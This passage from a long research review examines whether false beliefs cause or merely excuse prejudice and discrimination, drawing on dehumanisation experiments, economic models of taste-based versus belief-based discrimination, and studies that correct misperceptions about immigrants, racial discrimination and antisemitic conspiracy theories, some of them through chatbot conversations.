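Even if Smith is right, dehumanisation isn't a simple factual error. He defines it as thinking of others as creatures with less value in themselves than human beings, so the belief includes a judgement about how much they count. Biology can't easily refute it either, because the supposed inhumanity is a hidden essence. Smith points out that the Nazis never denied that Jews looked human, and he thinks they made Jews wear a yellow star because it was hard to tell them from other Germans by sight. People who dehumanise others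 narrow their concern because of a belief, as Carl would if he gave newcomers less weight because he thought they felt hardship less.

### Harm for money and harm as punishment

The two sides may be describing different kinds of violence. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments with Americans recruited online. It distinguishes between harming someone to get something else and harming someone because he deserves it. The experiments measured dehumanisation by asking participants how far the victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate.

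In the first experiment, 187 people gave their opinions either on sweatshops and animal experiments or on executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. Those who thought sweatshop workers and laboratory animals had less of a mind were more willing to accept their treatment (a correlation of −0.39). For murderers and enemy soldiers, there was almost no correlation (−0.01). The second experiment asked some people about drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians and others about drone strikes that kill terrorists. Those who saw less humanity in the civilians approved more of the strikes (−0.34), but there was no reliable relationship between approval and the humanity people saw in the terrorists.

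These correlations can't show which came first, so the third experiment changed how participants saw the victim. In it, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read only that he was a man, and the rest read that he was John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table gives their average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7.

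| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| His treatment of women | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Knowing about John made people less willing to hurt him for money, but no less willing to hurt him as punishment. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between the two rows narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" is also a very mild form of dehumanisation, since it leaves out his personality without denying that he has one.

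Rai and colleagues then asked whether thinking about harm changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated his mental capacities at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among those who imagined no harm. Those who imagined doing it to punish a cruel man didn't give lower ratings. In the last experiment the stranger was asleep, which made him seem less aware to begin with. People who imagined punishing him rated his mental capacities higher than people who didn't (3.60 against 2.98), perhaps because punishment has little point if the victim can't understand it.

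Nobody in these studies hurt anyone, and most real persecution involves both greed and righteousness. Katrina Fincher and colleagues also objected that the measure leaves out other forms of dehumanisation, though Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defend the narrow definition as more precise in *Reply to Fincher et al*. Smith similarly objects to theories that equate dehumanisation with denying people's mental capacities. The Nazis thought that Jews were plotting to rule the world, so they considered them intelligent while calling them subhuman. The experiments therefore count against one version of the dehumanisation hypothesis but don't test Smith's.

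Nazi propaganda contains some signs of both kinds of hostility. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words about mental states in passages referring to Jews from 140 pieces of propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. Words for feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", became rarer in the years before July 1941, the date they use for the start of the Holocaust. Words for planning and intention became more common after that date. The early change could have made readers indifferent to what happened to Jews, and the later one could have made Jews seem more menacing. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, most of the missing months came before the killing began, and the word counts can't show what anyone believed.

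Harm for gain mostly reflects a narrow scope of concern. Someone who buys sweatshop clothes need not want the workers to suffer, but he gives their suffering little weight, and a vivid account of their lives might make him care more. People who harm others as punishment often have an ordinary scope of concern and ordinary values. The medieval accuser who believed that Jews had murdered a child already knew that they were human, and he wanted justice for the child, as most people would. If he was sincere, proof that they were innocent should have changed his mind. Rodger's case was different. The women had preferred other men, as he claimed, but he was wrong to think that this deserved punishment.

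## Whether false beliefs cause discrimination or excuse it

A medieval accuser may have hated his Jewish neighbours long before he heard the false story that they had murdered a child. If so, the story only gave him an excuse to attack them, and disproving it would have removed the excuse but not the hatred. According to the justification account, much prejudice works this way.

### Dislike first, reasons afterwards

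The psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman set out the best-known version of this account in 2003, in *A Justification-Suppression Model of the Expression and Experience of Prejudice*. They define prejudice as a negative evaluation of people based on their group, dropping Allport's requirement that it involve a faulty and inflexible generalisation. In their model, a person first comes to dislike a group, then holds the dislike back because other people would disapprove, because he thinks of himself as fair, or because he feels some sympathy for the group. Later he comes across a belief that makes the dislike seem warranted, such as a stereotype or the idea that the group brought its troubles on itself, and he can express the dislike without shame. Holding back takes effort, so people welcome such beliefs and sometimes look for them.

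Greg, who wants the newcomers to do badly, could be an example. If people in his town disapprove of open hostility, he might keep quiet and even vote to let the newcomers settle. Once he hears that they will do 15 points of harm, he can oppose them openly and give concern for the town as his reason. Ben, who wishes the newcomers well, also turns against them when he hears the story. A pollster who interviewed both men before and after would record the same change and hear the same reason for it, even though the story changed Ben's mind and only made Greg feel free to say what he already thought.

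In *Stereotypes as Justifications of Prejudice* (2011), Crandall and three colleagues tested whether people can dislike a group before they hold any beliefs about it. They chose groups that their participants knew nothing about and repeatedly paired each one with something pleasant or unpleasant. Participants came to feel good or bad about the groups without learning any facts about them. In the first of three experiments, the pairings went by too quickly to notice consciously. In all three, participants then described the groups paired with unpleasant things as colder than the others, but not as less competent.

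This is good evidence that a stereotype can grow out of a feeling, but weaker evidence that the participants were making excuses. Calling a group cold is close to saying that you dislike it. Calling it incompetent would be a more distinct belief, but the unpleasant pairings didn't lead participants to do that. The participants also had little to excuse, since few people would blame them for disliking a group that nobody has heard of. They may instead have made an error of reasoning by treating their own unease as evidence about the group, like someone who feels nervous on a strange street and decides that it must be dangerous.

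Studies of helping test a different part of the model, the claim that people hold their dislike back until they have a reason to act on it. In *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks*, Saucier, Miller and Doucet pooled experiments that compared how much help Black and white people received. Over 48 comparisons, the two groups received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations that could easily be chance. But Black people were at more of a disadvantage when potential helpers could find a reason for refusing that was unrelated to race, such as the time helping would take. Such a reason may be true, so an excuse doesn't have to be a false belief about the out-group.

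A narrow scope of concern could produce the same pattern without any excuses. Suppose a passer-by gives a white stranger's welfare a weight of 1 and a Black stranger's a weight of 0.8, and helps whenever the weighted benefit exceeds the burden on himself. If the benefit is 10 and the burden is 2, he helps both. If helping takes all afternoon and the burden rises to 9, he helps the white stranger (10 − 9 = +1) but not the Black one (8 − 9 = −1). He discriminates only when helping is a large burden, although he isn't hiding anything from himself or anyone else. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the available excuses while keeping the burden of helping the same.

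### Feelings and beliefs as predictors

If beliefs are mostly excuses, people's feelings about a group should predict how they treat it better than their beliefs about it do. *Legitimating Racial Discrimination* (Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken, 2008) combined 57 studies that measured both racial attitudes and discrimination. Overall, attitudes were moderately correlated with discrimination. The correlation was about twice as large for emotional prejudices, such as fear or dislike of a group, as for stereotypes and other beliefs, so emotional prejudices accounted for about four times as much of the variation in discrimination.

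Their other main result, which is more surprising, is that emotions were related both to the discrimination people reported and to the discrimination researchers observed, while beliefs were related only to what people reported. On the justification account, we would expect roughly this result, because beliefs are part of the story people tell about their behaviour. But people who answer questions about their beliefs and then about their behaviour may also try to keep their answers consistent, which would create a correlation whatever caused the behaviour.

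Other research suggests the same. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* describes four studies in which admiration, envy, contempt and pity were better predictors than stereotypes of people's tendencies to help or harm a group.

None of this shows that the feelings came first. Suppose that beliefs and feelings correlate at 0.5, and feelings and discrimination at 0.4. (These figures are invented.) There are at least two ways to get them:

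- False beliefs cause hostile feelings, and the feelings cause discrimination. Beliefs then correlate with discrimination at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Hostile feelings come first and cause both the false beliefs and the discrimination. The correlation between beliefs and discrimination is again 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

In both cases, feelings predict discrimination twice as well as beliefs do, but correcting the beliefs would reduce discrimination only in the first. If the medieval accuser was sincere, he is an example of the first case. A psychologist would find that his anger predicted his violence better than his belief did, even though the belief led to both.

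Some of the correlations may also have little to do with race. A note in *Legitimating Racial Discrimination* points out that certain studies recorded only how participants treated members of the out-group, not how they treated their own group. Someone who scores high on a measure of racial hostility and then behaves aggressively towards a Black stranger might have been just as aggressive towards a white one.

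### What an offer of work reveals

Economists have had a similar argument about employers since the 1950s. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste. An employer who dislikes a group behaves as if hiring one of its members cost him something on top of the wage. In the 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described employers who have no such dislike but can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they judge him partly by his group's average. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

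In Phelps's version the groups differ for some outside reason, while in Arrow's the employers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little of a group and won't give its members skilled jobs, those members have less reason to train for them, and the next employer who checks will find that they are less skilled.

An employer who turns away good workers because he dislikes them loses money, and a rival who hires them may drive him out of business. Relying on accurate group averages loses him nothing, and some economists have called this "efficient discrimination". In Phelps's and Arrow's theories, employers are right about these averages, so neither theory covers the false-belief account, in which employers discriminate because they are wrong.

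A simple formula has room for both distaste and error:

offer = believed productivity − distaste

Suppose that members of a group would produce 100 a day, as other workers do, and that three employers each offer them 85.

| | Believed productivity | Distaste | Offer | Offer after learning and accepting the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 100 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
| Ivor | 85 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
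| Joan | 92 | 7 | 85 | 93 |

Helen knows exactly how good these workers are but doesn't want them around. Ivor has nothing against them but mistakenly thinks they are worse at the job. Joan is partly mistaken about their ability and partly hostile. All three make the workers the same offer, and many other combinations of error and hostility would lead to it too.

An investigator who knows that true productivity is 100, and assumes that the employers know it too, will conclude that each has a distaste of 15. That is correct for Helen, 8 points too high for Joan and completely wrong for Ivor. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, prove a general version of this result. Many studies compare how employers, lenders or police officers treat two groups with how the groups actually perform, and attribute to taste any difference that performance doesn't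 explain. This works only if the decision-makers have accurate beliefs, because otherwise the investigator counts their mistakes as animosity.

The mistake can also make people look less hostile than they are. Suppose the group's true productivity is 90, but Helen still believes it is 100 and offers 85. The investigator sees a shortfall of only 5, although Helen's distaste is 15, because she overestimates the workers' productivity by 10.

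Economists had largely ignored this problem. Bohren and colleagues examined 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Discrimination was found in 102 of them, and 65 discussed whether it came from tastes or beliefs, but only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be wrong and only 7 tested whether they were. Any of the other papers that attributed discrimination to taste may have been describing employers like Ivor.

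### Telling distaste from error

The most direct remedy is to ask decision-makers what they believe and use their answers in the formula instead of the true values. Another is to give them more information about each individual and see whether the discrimination shrinks.

To see why that would help, suppose an employer estimates an applicant's ability by combining a test score with the average she expects from the applicant's group, giving the score four times as much weight as the average. She thinks men average 5 and hires a man if her estimate for him is at least 6, so he needs to score 6.25. Women need to score 6.75. There are two simple explanations. She may apply the same standard to women but believe they average only 3. Or she may believe women also average 5 but dislike hiring them, and so require an estimate of 6.4. If she could see four scores for each applicant instead of one,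 the group average would count for much less in her estimates.

| Why women need a higher score | Extra points needed with one score | Extra points needed with four scores |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that women average 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| She dislikes hiring women | 0.5 | 0.425 |

More evidence about individuals removes most of the gap if the gap comes from a belief about the group, but little of it if the gap comes from distaste. The method can't show whether the belief is accurate, because an employer who was right about the women's average would behave the same way as one who was wrong. The added evidence must also be of the same kind as the original. If the employer sees a diploma as well as a score, she may trust men's diplomas more than women's, which would distort the comparison.

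Katherine Coffman, Christine Exley and Muriel Niederle used a third method in 2021. They had participants act as employers and choose between workers from two groups that differed in average performance. The researchers told some employers that the groups were men and women, and gave others a neutral label such as birth month. Bohren and colleagues explain that any extra discrimination under the gender label must come from taste, because the performance figures are the same under both labels. Employers were reluctant to hire from the weaker group under either label, so Coffman and her colleagues concluded that discrimination against women came mainly from beliefs about averages, with some favouritism towards the employer's own group. This method only works in a laboratory, because real employers never see a neutral label in place of a woman's gender.

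### An experiment with real mistakes

To show how far the usual method can go wrong, Bohren and colleagues ran a small labour market online. They had 589 workers from the United States and India answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people then acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles, which listed age, sex, country and details such as a favourite film, and said how much they would pay to hire each worker. A hired worker earned the employer one cent for each correct answer. The researchers set the actual payment by a random draw, so employers did best by offering exactly what they thought a worker was worth. Afterwards, the employers guessed the average score of each group.

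| | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Americans compared with Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Younger workers compared with older | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

Employers offered Indians about 2 cents more than Americans, although the Indians scored no better. (Americans scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance.) The employers expected Indians to score 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the offers. An economist who used the standard method would have wrongly concluded that they were prejudiced against Americans. If the employers had any distaste, it was for Indians, and it lowered their offers by about half a cent. They did not favor workers from their own country either, and if anything slightly favored those from the other.

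The standard method gives an even odder result for men, implying a prejudice against them worth 2.27 cents, because they outscored women by 3.32 points but received offers only 1.05 cents higher. Employers thought men were only 1.89 points better, and accounting for that belief reduces the implied prejudice to 0.84 cents. Bohren and colleagues suggest that employers may also have thought it fair to pay men and women similar amounts. The formula would count this as a taste, but few people would call it animosity.

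Employers could lose money by bidding too high, and Bohren and colleagues think this may have made them cautious. If so, some of the apparent distaste in the leftover figures may be a reluctance to bet much on a guess about a group. Mistaken beliefs fit the average gaps well, but they are a poor guide to what any particular employer did, since an employer's beliefs about a group correlated with their offers to its members at only 0.10 to 0.15.

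Next, the researchers told the employers the true average for each group and asked them to bid on ten more profiles. In the simplest comparison, the advantage of Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The disadvantage of women grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.7, although this change is statistically convincing only when the analysis also accounts for the workers' country and age. Correcting a mistake brings offers closer to the facts, which can make them less equal. Here employers had underestimated the difference between men and women, so learning the true averages increased their discrimination against women.

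Bohren and colleagues didn't ask about beliefs a second time, and some employers may have changed their bids because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. The setting probably also reduced hostility, because the employers knew that researchers were watching, saw no photographs and would never meet anyone they hired. The experiment is therefore better at showing that economists can mistake error for distaste than at showing how much real discrimination comes from error. In the version published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues still put the share of empirical papers that consider inaccurate beliefs below 7 per cent.

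Outside a laboratory, investigators often can't measure true productivity either. Bohren and colleagues mention that police officers are more likely to understate a speeding driver's speed if the driver is white, so official records would misrepresent how white drivers' speeding compares with that of other drivers. Minority baseball pitchers expect umpires to be biased against them and change how they throw, which makes their results look worse than their ability. An employer who took statistics like these as accurate would form a new false belief from them.

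### Where the false belief came from

Ivor offers 100 once he accepts the true figure, so his low offer depended on his false belief. But that belief may not have been an innocent mistake.

False beliefs may cause discrimination rather than excuse it. Bohren and colleagues describe several ways people come to misjudge a group without disliking it. People exaggerate whatever makes a group distinctive, so someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states may think that most Floridians are old. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang have argued that American bail judges hold inaccurate stereotypes of this kind about the risk of releasing Black defendants. An employer may also be right about a whole group but not realise that only its most able members apply to him. If he stops hiring from the group, he may never discover his mistake.

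But Ivor may have disliked the group first and accepted the figure of 85 because it suited him. Arrow remarked in 1973 that employers may be more ready to accept probabilities that fit what they already do. Uhlmann, Brescoll and Machery (2010) give some evidence that this happens. They discuss Bayesian racism, the belief that it is rational to discriminate against individuals on the basis of stereotypes about their race. This belief correlates highly with negative feelings towards minorities and with a wish to keep low-status groups in that position, and people who hold it tend to score lower on measures of rational thinking. These are correlations too, so they can't show that the feelings produced the belief, but they are a reason not to assume that someone who defends discrimination by citing averages formed his view by studying them.

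The employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment stated their beliefs only after making their offers, so the researchers tried to rule out such rationalising. They promised half of the employers a large reward for accurate guesses. An employer who was inventing figures to justify his offers should have stopped when it cost him money, but the two halves gave nearly identical answers. This suggests that the employers believed their figures. The test is less informative about people who have sincerely persuaded themselves, because if Ivor's dislike has convinced him that the figure is 85, he will give 85 as his answer even when accuracy is rewarded.

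Bohren and colleagues also propose using correct information to distinguish people who are misinformed from people whose beliefs mask animus. They expect reliable figures to change the behaviour of the first group but not the second. This is a reasonable first guess, but either prediction can fail. A misinformed employer may not change if his friends have warned him that the people who publish such figures always lie, and he would then be mistaken for a hostile one. Begby describes prejudice surviving refutation in this way.

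A hostile employer, however, may change his behavior when his false belief is corrected. Crandall and Eshleman's model predicts that people hold back a dislike when they have no acceptable reason to express it. Suppose two Ivors both believe the figure is 85, and neither would admit to any distaste for the group. The first got the figure from a careless newspaper article. The second has disliked the group since childhood and seized on the same article because it allowed him to offer less. When they learn that the true figure is 100, both raise their offers, the first because he no longer has a reason to pay less and the second because he no longer has an excuse. An economist would record both as having inaccurate beliefs and no distaste. They would behave differently only if someone gave them another article, perhaps claiming that members of the group are just as productive but tend to steal.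 The first Ivor might ask for evidence, while the second would be inclined to believe it immediately.

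## What happens when false beliefs about out-groups are corrected

Researchers can test whether a false belief makes people hostile by correcting it for a randomly chosen half of a group. If the hostility depended on the error, those who learned the truth should end up less hostile than the other half. Many of these experiments concern immigration, because official statistics exist and most people guess them badly.

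### How many immigrants there are

In one survey, Americans thought 28 per cent of the population came from abroad, when the true figure was 12 per cent. People who guess more accurately also tend to view immigration more favourably. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven experiments over 11 years to test whether wrong guesses cause unfavourable views. Some participants only gave their opinions. Others first guessed how many people in every 100 were immigrants, read that the Census Bureau put the number at about 12, or did both.

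Learning the true figure changed people's guesses but did not fully correct them. On the politics site Good Authority, Sides reports that in one experiment estimates fell by six points among people who read the figure, and by 11 points among those who guessed first and then saw the correction. Someone who had first guessed 28 would still be at 17 after an 11-point drop.

Correcting people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population didn't consistently change their views on immigration policy. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) report four surveys in which non-Hispanic Americans said what policy they wanted, from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who saw the correct figure after guessing averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 among those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make them more restrictive. In 2008, people who read the figure averaged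 3.53, less restrictive than the 3.83 among those who guessed. Two surveys from 2010, combined, showed almost no effect. People whose guesses were furthest from the truth moved no more than anyone else, and figures for a person's own ZIP code made no difference either.

Sides suggests that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then come up with a number that fits, which is the justification account applied to a statistic. But a sincere belief about harm could also survive the correction. Suppose a man blames immigrants for the long wait at his local hospital. Learning that immigrants are 12% of the population, not 28%, doesn't shorten the wait, and he may conclude that each immigrant uses the hospital more than twice as much as he had thought.

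### What immigrants are like

Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, corrected beliefs about immigrants themselves as well as their number. Participants guessed the share of immigrants in the US population, the share of undocumented immigrants, and the percentages of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half then saw each guess next to the official figure. The errors were large; in the first experiment, participants thought about 24 per cent of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was around 6 per cent.

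The first experiment had 1,193 participants, and the second had 802, most of whom answered the questions again four weeks later. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who saw the true figures and people who didn't. Positive numbers mean more favourable answers.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Second experiment, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs close to the figures, such as whether immigrants commit more crimes | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
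| General opinions, such as whether immigrants bring more advantages than disadvantages | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Views on immigration policy | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Donations to a pro-immigrant charity | 0.07 | 0.22 | not measured |

The effect is smaller on questions less closely related to the facts supplied. Neither immediate effect on policy views is statistically reliable, although the effect measured later is. People became somewhat more willing to admit legal immigrants but hardly changed their minds about legalising undocumented ones.

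The evidence on behaviour is mixed. People who saw the true figures gave 36 per cent more to the charity in the second experiment, but there was no reliable difference in the first. Seeing the figures didn't make participants more likely to sign a real petition for more green cards in either experiment.

Most of the change in these averages came from Republicans and others who began with negative views. Grigorieff and colleagues had thought the opposite might happen, because people often resist information that conflicts with their politics.

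### Reminding people of immigration

Telling people about immigrants also makes them think about immigrants, which can itself change their views. For *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed 22,506 people in five European countries and the United States. They asked some participants about immigration before taxes and welfare, and others in the reverse order. Those asked about immigration first supported less redistribution to the poor and promised less of a possible $1,000 prize to charities for people on low incomes, even though they had received no new information.

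Other participants watched a short video that gave the true share of immigrants in their country, showed where immigrants really come from, or told the story of a hard-working immigrant. The factual videos did not raise support for redistribution, and if anything slightly lowered it. The story did more to improve views of immigration than the facts did, but it didn't fully cancel the effect of bringing up the topic.

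These results conflict less with those of Grigorieff and colleagues than they seem to. In the six-country survey, the best predictor of low support for redistribution was the belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare state. Immigrants' numbers and countries of origin have little bearing on that belief, whereas figures on jobs, prison and English are directly relevant to common complaints about immigrants. The comparison groups also differed. Alesina and colleagues compared people who had watched a video about immigration with people who hadn't, so the facts had to offset the negative effect of being reminded of immigration. In the experiments by Grigorieff and colleagues, everyone had first guessed the same five figures, so both groups were already thinking about immigration.

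The choice of fact can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants rely on welfare. This was the complaint that seemed to matter most, but correcting it had only a muted effect. In their subtitle, they attribute this to "Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts". Someone who shifts the goalposts accepts that immigrants don't claim much welfare and then objects to something else about them.

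The six-country survey also suggests that it is hard to get corrections to the people who need them. At the end of the survey, Alesina and colleagues offered to sell some participants the correct answers. Only about half were willing to pay 50 cents or more, and the most mistaken participants were the least willing to pay.

### Discrimination and its remedies

People can also be wrong about how others treat an out-group. Haaland and Roth (2023), in *Beliefs about Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, asked Americans how much employers discriminate against Black job applicants, and gave some of them information about the true extent. In the 2019 version of the study, 55 per cent of participants overestimated the discrimination, and Republicans were 19 percentage points less likely than Democrats to do so.

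Haaland and Roth found that information about racial discrimination brought people's beliefs about its extent closer together, but their support for policies to help Black Americans did not converge in the same way. In another version of the paper, also from 2019, they report the same pattern for Republicans and Democrats, and say that the gap in the two parties' political behaviour didn't narrow. So most of the disagreement about these policies didn't depend on how much discrimination people thought there was.

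An attitude that survives the correction of one false belief may still depend on other factual beliefs. In *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2024) found that Americans disagree about the size of racial income gaps, but disagree most about their causes. White Republicans are more likely to attribute the gaps to what individuals do. According to Stantcheva and Ferroni, beliefs about causes are also the most closely related to support for redistribution, and their experiments confirmed this. Someone who learns the true rate of hiring discrimination could still believe that the income gap has another cause. That belief is harder to correct with a single statistic, and it is partly a judgement about responsibility.

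### Conspiracy theories about Jews

Mistaken statistics about immigrants are fairly mild errors. The medieval accuser believed something much worse about his Jewish neighbours. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, is the closest modern test, and it uses the successors of that belief. The participants were 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six such theories was more likely true than false, including that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research and released it in November 2025.

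Participants explained in their own words what they believed and why, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the belief with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, instructed to talk them out of it. Others chatted with the model about working from home. A third group had the same irrelevant chat, then read a message that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no evidence against it. Everyone rated how favourably they saw Jews, also from 0 to 100, before and after.

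| Effect of the debunking conversation | Compared with the irrelevant chat | Compared with the chat and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the theory | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Favourability towards Jews, the 266 who began below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 |

For participants as a whole, the change in favourability could easily be due to chance. But most of them reported little hostility that a correction could reduce. Nearly four fifths of these believers rated Jews at 50 or higher at the start. A person can evidently believe that a secret Jewish group runs the world's governments and still report no dislike of Jews, which counts against any account on which the belief leads directly to hatred.

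Among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, correction raised the average rating by 7.3 points from about 29, roughly a third of the way to the middle of the scale. The warning made clear what the researchers disapproved of but had much less effect, so a wish to please them probably doesn't explain the change.

This is some of the best evidence that false beliefs contribute to hostility. There is also a little evidence that introducing a false belief increases prejudice. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 57 people became more prejudiced after reading the false claim that Jews had stayed away from work on 11 September 2001.

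However, the conversations may have done more than correct an error. *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand's slides about the study, lists examples of the model's arguments. Most are plainly about evidence, such as the Nazis' own records of the killings. But another is that George Soros's foundations have given away more than $32 billion, which is both evidence against the idea that he acts only for himself and a reason to think well of him. Some participants may have warmed to Jews because they heard something good about them, whether or not their belief in the conspiracy changed.

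The researchers contacted everyone again about five weeks later, and 896 people replied. Among those who had discussed their theory, average confidence had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, and was now 70. Whether the effect on favourability lasted is less certain. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53 per cent of it remained among the people who began with unfavourable views. They based this estimate on whether individuals who changed a lot at first were still different later. When they compared the debunking group's later ratings directly with those of the other groups, they found no reliable difference, perhaps because this group was small.

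### What political opponents believe

Americans are often wrong about what the other party thinks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked Democrats and Republicans how much they cared about the environment when they shopped, then had them guess the other side's answers. The average Republican mildly favoured green products, but Democrats thought the average Republican opposed them. Republicans made a much smaller error about Democrats.

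Each participant then spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Their guesses improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. People whose guesses improved most also warmed most. That fits the false-belief account, but people who paid more attention to the chatbot might have changed more on both measures without one change causing the other.

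The chatbot understated how much Republicans care about the environment, giving a score of 3.1 out of 5 when real Republicans averaged 3.7. Democrats still learned something from it because their own guesses had been even further off.

A later experiment compared Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot with Democrats who either debated cats versus dogs with an ordinary chatbot or played *Space Invaders*. The first group rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, and both of the other groups rated them at 17. A repeat with 1,104 Democrats again found a clear difference straight after the conversation, but a week later the difference had shrunk to about a tenth of that size and was no longer statistically significant. Pooled data from the two experiments showed a small lasting effect, mostly among the strongest partisans.

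The conversations also affected whether people chose to talk to someone from the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 1,069 participants a choice between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and spending them thinking about their own death. Among those who had discussed immigration with a chatbot representing the other party, 67 per cent chose to talk, compared with 61 per cent of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

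People avoid conversations with opponents, so very few would get this kind of correction by accident. In another of the experiments, participants regarded three minutes with a real opponent as about as unpleasant as ten minutes thinking about death. When a chatbot replaced the opponent, the figure was five minutes.

### Stories and contact

A conversation with an imitation Republican corrects beliefs, but it is also a kind of contact with the out-group. Psychologists have long thought that meeting members of an out-group reduces prejudice. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), which describes a chatbot that speaks on behalf of an out-group, lists the theory's four conditions: equal status, shared goals, cooperation, and institutional support.

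Contact with an out-group would support the false-belief account if it worked mainly by teaching people facts. It does teach them some, but Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500 effects in which reduced anxiety and increased empathy mattered more than knowledge. They also describe a study in which political opponents grew less hostile after telling each other about their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. Researchers still dispute how strong the evidence is that contact works.

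Deep canvassing provides a cleaner comparison between facts and feelings. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories about the group in question. In three experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect, but adding stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the other two experiments, stories reduced prejudice against transgender people by 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

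Conversations with language models can also reduce prejudice. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk to a model about either immigration or smartphones. The conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers could still detect a reduction five weeks later, during the 2024 election. Prejudice tended to fall most among people who told the model they had no personal experience of immigration and then heard an immigrant's story from it. Exchanges of information did not predict a change in prejudice.

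This need not contradict the study of conspiracy theories, in which evidence seemed to change people's minds. That study used a model to rebut one particular claim, with evidence chosen to answer the reasons each person had given. Prejudice against undocumented immigrants may not rest on such a specific claim. Stories also contain facts. Someone who hears why a family fled has learned something about immigrants, even if their beliefs about the statistics stay the same, so the success of stories doesn't prove that false beliefs were irrelevant.

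How someone argues also matters. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the political views participants felt most strongly about. Participants' feelings towards people who disagreed with them improved more when the chatbot listened actively and seemed open to what they said.

Another approach tries to change whom people see as part of the out-group, rather than what they believe about it. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) describes an experiment with 658 white American adults, in which a language model encouraged some of them to think of Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans. They became less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group, and those who had heard about a shared American identity were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on what participants did. Carl might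 give the newcomers' welfare more weight if he came to see them as part of his town, but this experiment suggests that changing how he classifies them may not be enough.

### What a small effect can mean

Grigorieff and colleagues provide the best available measure of how much disagreement a correction removes, because they compared its effects with the gap between Democrats and Republicans who hadn't seen the true figures. In their first experiment, the correction shifted beliefs closely related to those figures by 70 per cent of the party gap, general opinions of immigrants by 28 per cent, and policy views by 9 per cent. In the second experiment, the percentages were 47, 12 and 6. Correcting a few errors therefore changes people's factual beliefs considerably, their opinions of the group somewhat, and their policy views only a little.

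A correction can have a small effect for several reasons, so the other 90 per cent of the policy gap need not come from different values. Suppose three more residents of the town tell a pollster that the newcomers will do 15 points of harm. All three then hear that the true figure is 2, and each one's support rises by only a point, from −5 to −4.

| | Weight on newcomers' welfare | Harm expected before | Harm expected after |
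|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 1 | 15 | 14 |
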